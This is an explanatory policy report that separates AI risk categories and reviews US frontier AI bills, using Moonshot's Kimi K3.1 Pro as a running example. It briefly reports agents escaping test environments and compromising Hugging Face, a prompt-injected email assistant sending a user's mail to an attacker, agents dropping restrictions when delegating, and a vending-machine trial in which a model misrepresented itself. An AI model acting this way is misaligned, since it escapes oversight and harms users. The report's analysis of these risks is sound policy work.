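# Distinguishing risk categories in AI policy: frontier development, autonomous agents, foreign-hosted apps, open models and workplace tools

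## How a model reaches its users, and who controls each step

Laws and policy proposals on artificial intelligence deal with at least five subjects that public debate often groups together as "AI risk": the building of the most capable models, software agents that act with little supervision, apps that run on computers in another country, models that anyone can download, and AI tools that people use at work. The harms differ, and so do the parties who could prevent them. Toh and Jain observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that the label "AI" now covers both small teaching models and autonomous agents with tools, and that the worst each can do "differs by orders of magnitude".

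The five categories overlap because they describe different stages of one process. A developer trains a model, somebody runs it, somebody builds an app or an agent around it, and an organisation uses the result. One company may do nearly all of this, or four companies may split the work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, is a good example of these stages because users can reach it in several ways.

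### From training to use

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how it works. The input, such as a typed question, passes through the first layer of weights, the result passes through the next, and so on until the model produces an answer. During training, the developer starts with weights that are often random and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's output comes closer to the training data.

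Language models are trained more than once. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous collection of text and learns to predict the next word. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations, to turn it into a usable product. Much of a model's safety behaviour, including its refusal of dangerous requests, also comes from fine-tuning. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning a finished model is relatively cheap. Much of AI policy depends on that difference in cost, because few companies can create a leading model but many can alter one if they have its weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by putting Kimi K3, its model from July, through a much larger round of later-stage training.

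Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and the party whose computers run the model is the host. Hosting a large model can require more computing capacity than its developer has. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

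Who can host a model depends on whether its weights are secret. The developer of a closed model keeps them secret and sells access through a chat window or an API, a connection through which other software sends requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and train it further. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro began as a closed model and became an open-weight one. Moonshot offered it through its own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) described it on launch day as "not yet open weights", and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the files were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. For about two weeks, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model entirely by switching off its own servers. It lost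 that option once other people had copies, although the model was no more capable than before.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" are often used as synonyms, which causes confusion. In Rescorla's stricter sense, open-source AI means that the developer also publishes the whole training procedure, so that a third party could reproduce the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, find that most leading models called open source are only open-weight, because they come without their training data and training process. They treat openness as a spectrum, since developers can release more or fewer components under looser or tighter licences. The Kimi models are labelled inconsistently. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) calls K3 both "open-source" and "open-weight", while the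 terms of use of Databricks, a US company that offers Kimi models to its customers, call them "proprietary". The distinction matters for policy because a user who has only the weights can run, test and modify a model but cannot check what went into it.

The next stage is the product around the model. In a plain chat app, the model returns text and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human oversight. The model in an agent still produces only text, and a second program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, turns some of that text into action:

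1. The wrapper sends the user's request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. If the model needs a tool, it returns a specially structured message that names the tool.
3. The wrapper runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, without notifying the user.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary answer.

One tool might only look up a free slot in a calendar, while another can run any command on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Adding a tool requires no change to the weights, so two products built on the same model can differ greatly in the damage they could do.

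The last party in the chain is the organisation that puts the product to use. EU law calls it the deployer, and uses "provider" for the party that develops and supplies a model or system. Rescorla uses "model provider" for a company that both supplies the model and operates it. That works for most closed models, but open weights let one company supply a model and an unrelated party operate it, so the operator needs a separate name, the host.

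### Five questions about one product

Each of the five categories answers a different question about a product.

- How capable is the model? This is the concern of rules on frontier development. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, defines frontier models as the most advanced at a given time, so the membership keeps changing. Laws usually approximate the frontier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training.
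- What may it do without asking? This question defines the category of autonomous agents, and the answer lies in the wrapper's tools and permissions.
- Who hosts it, and under whose law? Foreign-hosted apps raise this one. The developer's nationality does not settle it, since a Chinese model can run in Ohio and an American one in Singapore.
- Can the release be recalled? For open-weight models the answer is no. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional": a developer can open a closed model later, but cannot close an open one. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself, so the admission carries some weight.
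- What decision does it serve? This is the question for workplace tools. Software that tidies up meeting notes and software that ranks job applicants may contain the same model.

Answering one question does not settle the others. A single product can fall into every category, and K3.1 Pro nearly does. Rescorla wrote in July that the best open models were generally less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap was small by October. Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. The model is therefore near the frontier. Anyone can download it, and Moonshot also serves it to users abroad and offers it in Kimi Code, its coding product.

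Moonshot AI can only partly control the last step, which is how people use the model's output to make decisions. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit users from relying on the output for decisions about identifiable people in employment, credit, housing and similar matters, but those terms apply to the company's own services. A separate licence covers firms that run their own copy of the weights, and whether such a firm may screen job applicants with the model depends mainly on its own country's employment and AI law.

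### The same model in four arrangements

Suppose a manufacturing firm in Germany wants to use K3.1 Pro. It could let employees use Moonshot's app, buy access from a US cloud company that offers the model, or run the weights on its own servers (self-hosting). It could also put the model inside a coding agent that can open the firm's files. German and EU law bind the firm's own conduct in all four cases. The last column of the table lists the additional law that applies, or the law that governs the host.

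| Arrangement | Who sees the prompts | Who can change the safeguards | Who can cut off access | Which country's law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own app | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot | Singapore's for the contract; China's for the parent company and any data held in China |
| US cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, for the copy it runs | The cloud company, or the US government through sanctions | US law for the host |
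| The firm's own servers | The firm | The firm | Nobody from a distance | Germany's and the EU's, together with the terms of the model's licence |
| Coding agent with file access | Whoever hosts the model, who also receives the contents of files that the agent reads | The host for the model; the firm for the agent's permissions | The host for the model; the firm for its files | The host's, as in whichever row above applies |

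The app gives Moonshot the most control. Its terms let the company use what users type to improve its services, unless users write in to opt out. The terms also let it suspend anyone's access at its discretion, without notice. Users contract with a company registered in Singapore, Singapore law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration there. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI Posts Singapore Role to Commercialize AI Technology* (2026) confirms that the user terms still named a Singapore company in October.

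Even under a Singapore contract, user data may be stored elsewhere. Moonshot AI's help page *Data Usage and Sharing* lists mainland China as the storage location, and its *Kimi Privacy Policy* commits the company to China's Personal Information Protection Law and Data Security Law. Both documents are on kimi.com, the site of the mainland service, and may not describe what happens to international users' prompts on kimi.ai. A German employee would need to find out what happens to those prompts before pasting a customer's contract into the app.

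When a US cloud company hosts the model, prompts go to that company's computers, in the United States or elsewhere, and Moonshot sees them only if the cloud company passes them on. For the German firm, the host is still foreign. The host can add filters, replace the version it runs, turn customers away or restrict how they use the model. Databricks, for example, forbids customers to use Kimi models to build competing ones. Moonshot keeps some commercial leverage through the K3 licence. According to the newsletter Interconnected, companies may use the model internally for free but need a deal with Moonshot to sell it as a service.

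Larger hosts may follow. In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 and wanted up to 30 percent of the related revenue, but agreement was far from certain, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), which cites Reuters. Washington could also end such arrangements through sanctions, which could reach a US host even if every prompt stayed in the US. China Money Network reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a technique called distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

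Self-hosting moves nearly all the control to the firm. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* includes the commands for downloading the model and serving it from a local machine. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and retire the model. Moonshot loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. It can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the correction works only if the people running the old version choose to install it.

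Moonshot's remaining influence over the model comes from what it did before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Every copy of the model includes this kind of safeguard, although anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model and may weaken the safeguard.

A model's size and doubts about its developer can limit the appeal of self-hosting. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as K3, whose files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Analysts cited by China Money Network expect most companies to struggle to run K3 themselves, which is a large part of why cloud hosting matters so much for this model. Self-hosting removes the worry about who reads the prompts, but Rescorla warns that a local model may still behave maliciously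 if an untrusted party trained it.

A coding agent is added to one of the other arrangements, since its model has to run somewhere. The user of a chat app decides what to paste in, but an agent with file access fetches material as it works, so the host may receive source code, or a password in a configuration file, that no employee typed in. If the firm hosts the model itself, that exposure largely disappears, but the agent can still delete or overwrite the wrong files. It may also read text that an attacker has planted in a document to redirect it, which is known as prompt injection. The safeguard the firm can control most directly is the agent's permissions, which determine the folders it can open, the commands it can run, and the commands that need a person's approval first.

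Policymakers who merge the five questions into one risk two errors. A rule can miss the harm it was meant to prevent. Sexton identifies such a gap in rules for frontier models that leave out the agentic systems companies build around them. A rule can also burden systems that cannot cause the harm. For example, a ban on Chinese models meant to keep data out of China would burden a firm that runs K3.1 Pro on its own servers and doesn't send its prompts to anyone else.

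## Frontier development: risks that begin before a model is released

Rules on frontier development apply to companies that train the most capable models, and some apply before such a company has a single customer for its model. The main federal bill in the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines the harms it is meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

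- The model gives someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Only deployment requires a release.

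### How harm can start inside the laboratory

A model's ability to help with weapons exists as soon as training ends, although this harm depends on release more than any other, because someone with bad intentions has to be able to reach the model. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities this year, including some in every major operating system and browser. Both defenders fixing the flaws and attackers trying to break in can use such a list, so access to the model matters from the first day, inside the company as well as outside.

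Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run and retrain it as freely as if the developer had published them. The FRONTIER Act therefore treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" even if no one has been harmed. Thieves may most want a model that a company has held back as too dangerous to sell.

Developers can lose control of a new model during testing, when they try it on difficult tasks in computing environments meant to be sealed off from the outside world. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their intended environment and compromised the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. A July press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who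 co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, includes a statement that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The statement does not name the developer, so it is unclear whether this was a separate incident. A law that applies to models only once they are released would come too late for such accidents.

Laboratories also use new models for their own work, especially AI research. In its fullest form, this becomes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a post about how far it had automated its own research. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". Many safety experts fear that under RSI, capabilities would improve faster than the methods for keeping models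 under control. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Companies have some interest in making their technology sound powerful, but they have less obvious reason to say that their safety methods are inadequate.

Predictions about the pace differ. In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In a later post, Pachocki and chief executive Sam Altman expected AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by that date, alongside its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes the later post as much more cautious. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic co-founder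 Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive as early as 2027.

Internal use is hard for outsiders to see. Customers can complain about a released model and researchers can test it, but they cannot examine a model that only the developer's staff can run. If a model with a hidden flaw helps train or test its successor, the flaw could carry over before anyone outside the company knows that either model exists. This is the main argument for making developers report on internal use as well as releases.

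### Where to draw the line

A frontier law needs a test for whom it covers, preferably one that a company can apply before it starts training. Training compute meets that condition because a developer can estimate it from its plans, using a standard approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are, in practice, the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, often shorter than a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The model first uses the weight in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations.

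Take a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but only about a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's frontier law. The model's developer would therefore have extra duties in the EU but none under the California law.

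Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a different design. It contains about a trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a small part of the network. About 32 billion parameters are active for any one token, and Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

K2 is below both thresholds. It used about a twelfth of the dense model's compute, although it has more than twice as many parameters in total and was trained on slightly more text. Mistakenly putting all trillion parameters into the formula would give 9.3 × 10²⁵, about nine times the EU threshold. To reach California's threshold with K2's design, Moonshot would have needed to train on around 520 trillion tokens, more than 33 times as many as it used.

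Compute measures how much calculation went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Better designs and better data let developers get more capability from the same compute. Distillation, the technique that a White House official accused Moonshot of using for K3, lets a developer benefit from computation that another company paid for. As these methods improve, a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) accepts that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

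The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers now use a lot of computing in later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. The FRONTIER Act adds those stages to the total, which matters for models that rely heavily on later training, such as K3.1 Pro.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is more direct. Evaluators can check whether a model finds exploitable flaws in software, or whether it gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. But a developer can test a model only after at least partly training it. Results also depend on the evaluators' tools and effort, so a poor test can make a dangerous model look harmless. US frontier laws mostly use capability tests as a second step, after compute determines whether the law covers a developer. The developer then sets its own capability thresholds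 and tests its models against them.

Perplexity is a possible yardstick that falls between compute and capability tests. It measures how well a model predicts text:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)**

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity is attractive to regulators because it describes the finished model, so a gain from an efficient design would show up even if the compute total stayed the same.

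A limit based on perplexity would leave a large gap, however, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory near the limit could keep improving its model's hacking or research skills, which are among the abilities that worry regulators most.

Another option is entity-based regulation, which regulates companies by size. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to apply frontier rules to organisations that spend above a set annual amount on AI research and development or on compute. The rules would focus on how the company behaves, while some rules for particular models and uses would remain but carry less weight.

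This approach suits the harms that begin before release, because security against theft, control over test environments and the use of AI in research are practices of a whole laboratory that carry over from one model to the next. A spending threshold also spares startups, but it can miss a company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. K2 illustrates the same problem for compute thresholds.

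Lawmakers' choice of financial measure also matters. A revenue threshold could miss a laboratory that trains powerful models but sells nothing, even though its risks would all be internal. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap because it would cover developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

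### The state laws

California enacted the first of the current state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large developers have the heaviest duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the core requirement as a public, company-wide plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. This plan, or "frontier AI framework", must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report when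 it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and violations can cost up to $1 million each.

SB 53's legal definition of catastrophic risks is wider than Brookings's description of them as outcomes of deployment. In its framework, Anthropic recommends a definition in line with SB 53's that also lists risks from the development, storage and use of a model by its developer. This wider wording brings the laboratory's own conduct within the law.

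Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closer to California's law. It too applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires published safety frameworks. New York sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting safety incidents, at 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

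*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in US and international legislation on frontier developers: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, an assessment of dangerous capabilities and steps to reduce the risk. Under California's SB 53, the developer writes the framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. The state can penalise a company for breaking its published commitments, but the law gives it no power to stop a release because those commitments were weak.

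SB 53 probably places only a modest burden on the largest companies. When Anthropic endorsed the bill before its enactment, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It also welcomed the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it thought "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The main effect on established laboratories is that they can no longer quietly drop those practices when competition gets tougher.

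### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has considered several ways to replace this set of state laws with a national one. The first detailed House text of the year was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June. According to commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the announcement of the Mythos model's hacking abilities prompted Trahan's support. Days before the draft's release, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

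The draft's main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these developers would have had to publish frameworks covering the security of their model weights, incident response and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have had to report critical incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes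 that most companies that only use AI could have ignored these provisions.

Much of the opposition concerned preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI safety, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry and labour groups too.

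#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. It replaces the single revenue threshold with three tiers of developers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
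| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A public safety framework that it must follow; a yearly independent audit; federal registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

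The verifiers would be private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had already used that standard. This balancing test has no fixed limit on risk, so a verifier could accept considerable danger from a model with large enough expected benefits in medicine or science.

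According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an order. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Because the orders could cover development and internal use, the government could act on a dangerous model that the company had no plans to sell.

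The coverage rules leave two gaps. Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the provision doesn't let it lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, as Anthropic expects they may, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The upper tiers also require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on training and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or report the risks of its internal use. It would still have to report critical incidents, and Commerce could issue an emergency order against it.

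The sponsors present the spending test as protection for small companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That is true of the expensive duties, but the lowest tier has no financial threshold. The bill counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer and must publish reports about it, though clearer wording could rule that reading out.

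Safety groups received the bill better than the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Purser welcomed its auditing provisions, which AVERI has an obvious reason to like, and its narrower preemption of state law. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, a restriction aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their laws on AI use and the protection of minors.

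LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

#### The Senate draft

A separate Senate bill could go further by letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on talks between the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would cover the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal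 of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the extent of the blocking power was still under discussion.

The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes a similar position. It argues that no private market for checking AI companies exists yet, so the government must do the job first and gradually hand it over to private assurers it has approved. That is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which depends on qualified private verifiers from the start.

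The evaluator's capacity also limits government testing. OpenAI's policy blueprint from June would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI were underfunded, it would miss deadlines, and developers could release models before their evaluations were finished.

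#### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June, Anthropic called for the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models, going further than existing proposals in Congress. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety advocates found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would require independent evaluators to check frontier developers' models and practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours about any imminent risk. They would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend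 on the result. This would prevent the most direct conflict of interest, but the developer could still choose a lenient firm.

To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to Hashim, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

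Hashim also criticises the draft for giving Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. The draft would also override the main state frontier laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does credit it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, all of which involve risks that can arise before a model is released.

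Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this explanation was inadequate, because a company that circulates a weak bill gives lawmakers a weak starting point. Cimino also conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", and by 20 October Anthropic had promised to rewrite it.

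The two bills differ mainly on whether the government needs a court ruling before it can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, which is safer if a dangerous model is about to escape or cause harm. But this also gives an administration a way to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft with that danger in mind, after the executive branch had targeted the company. Under Anthropic's version, the model could stay in use until a judge had ruled, but a model that can copy itself or attack other systems might do so before then.

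## Autonomous agents: risks that come from permission to act

An agent becomes dangerous when somebody lets it act, whereas a frontier model can be dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. A company that connects a model to its bank account takes on a risk that the same model does not pose in a chat window, even if the model is years behind the frontier.

### What counts as an agent

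Academic and policy definitions mostly match the earlier description of an agent as a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) stresses independent action over time with only occasional human supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, adds that an agent can plan its tasks and interact with its environment.

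A company could use three kinds of software to handle supplier invoices. On the first of each month, a fixed script pays every invoice that matches a purchase order. It runs unsupervised, but a programmer chose every step in advance. A chatbot can read the invoices and recommend which to pay, but a clerk decides and sends the money. An agent reads the invoices, emails a supplier about one that looks wrong, processes the reply and makes the payment. An AI model chooses the agent's steps as it goes, and they take effect before anyone reviews them.

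The script may well move more money than the agent, but its mistakes are easier to find in testing because it treats the same input the same way every time. Rescorla explains that nobody can reliably predict how an AI model will respond to new input, even input that closely resembles its training data, and that many models respond differently to the same prompt when given it twice. An agent that passes every test can therefore still misbehave.

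Researchers have proposed scales for agents' autonomy, including one with five levels. Autonomy can also vary by action within a single product. A firm might let a coding agent edit files freely, require it to ask before installing software, and give it no means of publishing anything.

### What permission adds to the risk

An agent's tools limit the harm it can do directly, but a tool that can run any command on a computer leaves few limits. Rescorla warns that reasoning about the safety of any given tool can be very difficult.

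Many tools need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software act in someone's name. An agent that works through an employee's account may inherit all of that employee's access, including to systems unrelated to the task. Anyone who hijacks the agent gets the same access. Prompt injection is one way to hijack it. In one of Rescorla's examples, an email assistant summarises a malicious message and then sends the user's emails to an attacker, even though the user did nothing careless.

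Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then over n steps:

**chance of a run with no errors = pⁿ**

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of completing 10 steps without an error, but only a 37 percent chance of completing 100. At 99.9 percent accuracy, its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents correct some of their mistakes and one mistake often leads to another. But they show why an agent that seems dependable in a short demonstration may be unreliable over a working day.

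Some agents can also start other agents and give them parts of a task. The person who approved the original task may not know how many copies are running or what each may do. An agent can also leave out a restriction from the original instructions when it passes work to another. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises one agent may be able to reach others connected to it.

Human checks can catch these errors, but they take time. An agent that needs approval for every step saves little work, and a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for the few actions that could be harmful or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

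A model can be highly capable without having permission to act. Such a model, with no tools, might explain how to exploit a software flaw, which makes it a concern for frontier rules, but it is not an agent because a person would have to carry out the attack.

The other is a modest model that can send payments of up to $200 each, to recipients it chooses, with no daily limit. It is an agent, although its training compute may be far below any legal threshold. If something goes wrong and it sends one payment a minute, it can lose $96,000 in an eight-hour day. A better model would make that loss less likely. A daily limit of $1,000 at the bank would cap the loss at that amount each day, however badly the model behaved.

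### What trials and incidents have shown

Anthropic ran one of the best-known trials of an agent in 2025. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the company had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set the prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. It once proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

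Anthropic repeated the trial later that year with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results improved substantially in its own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

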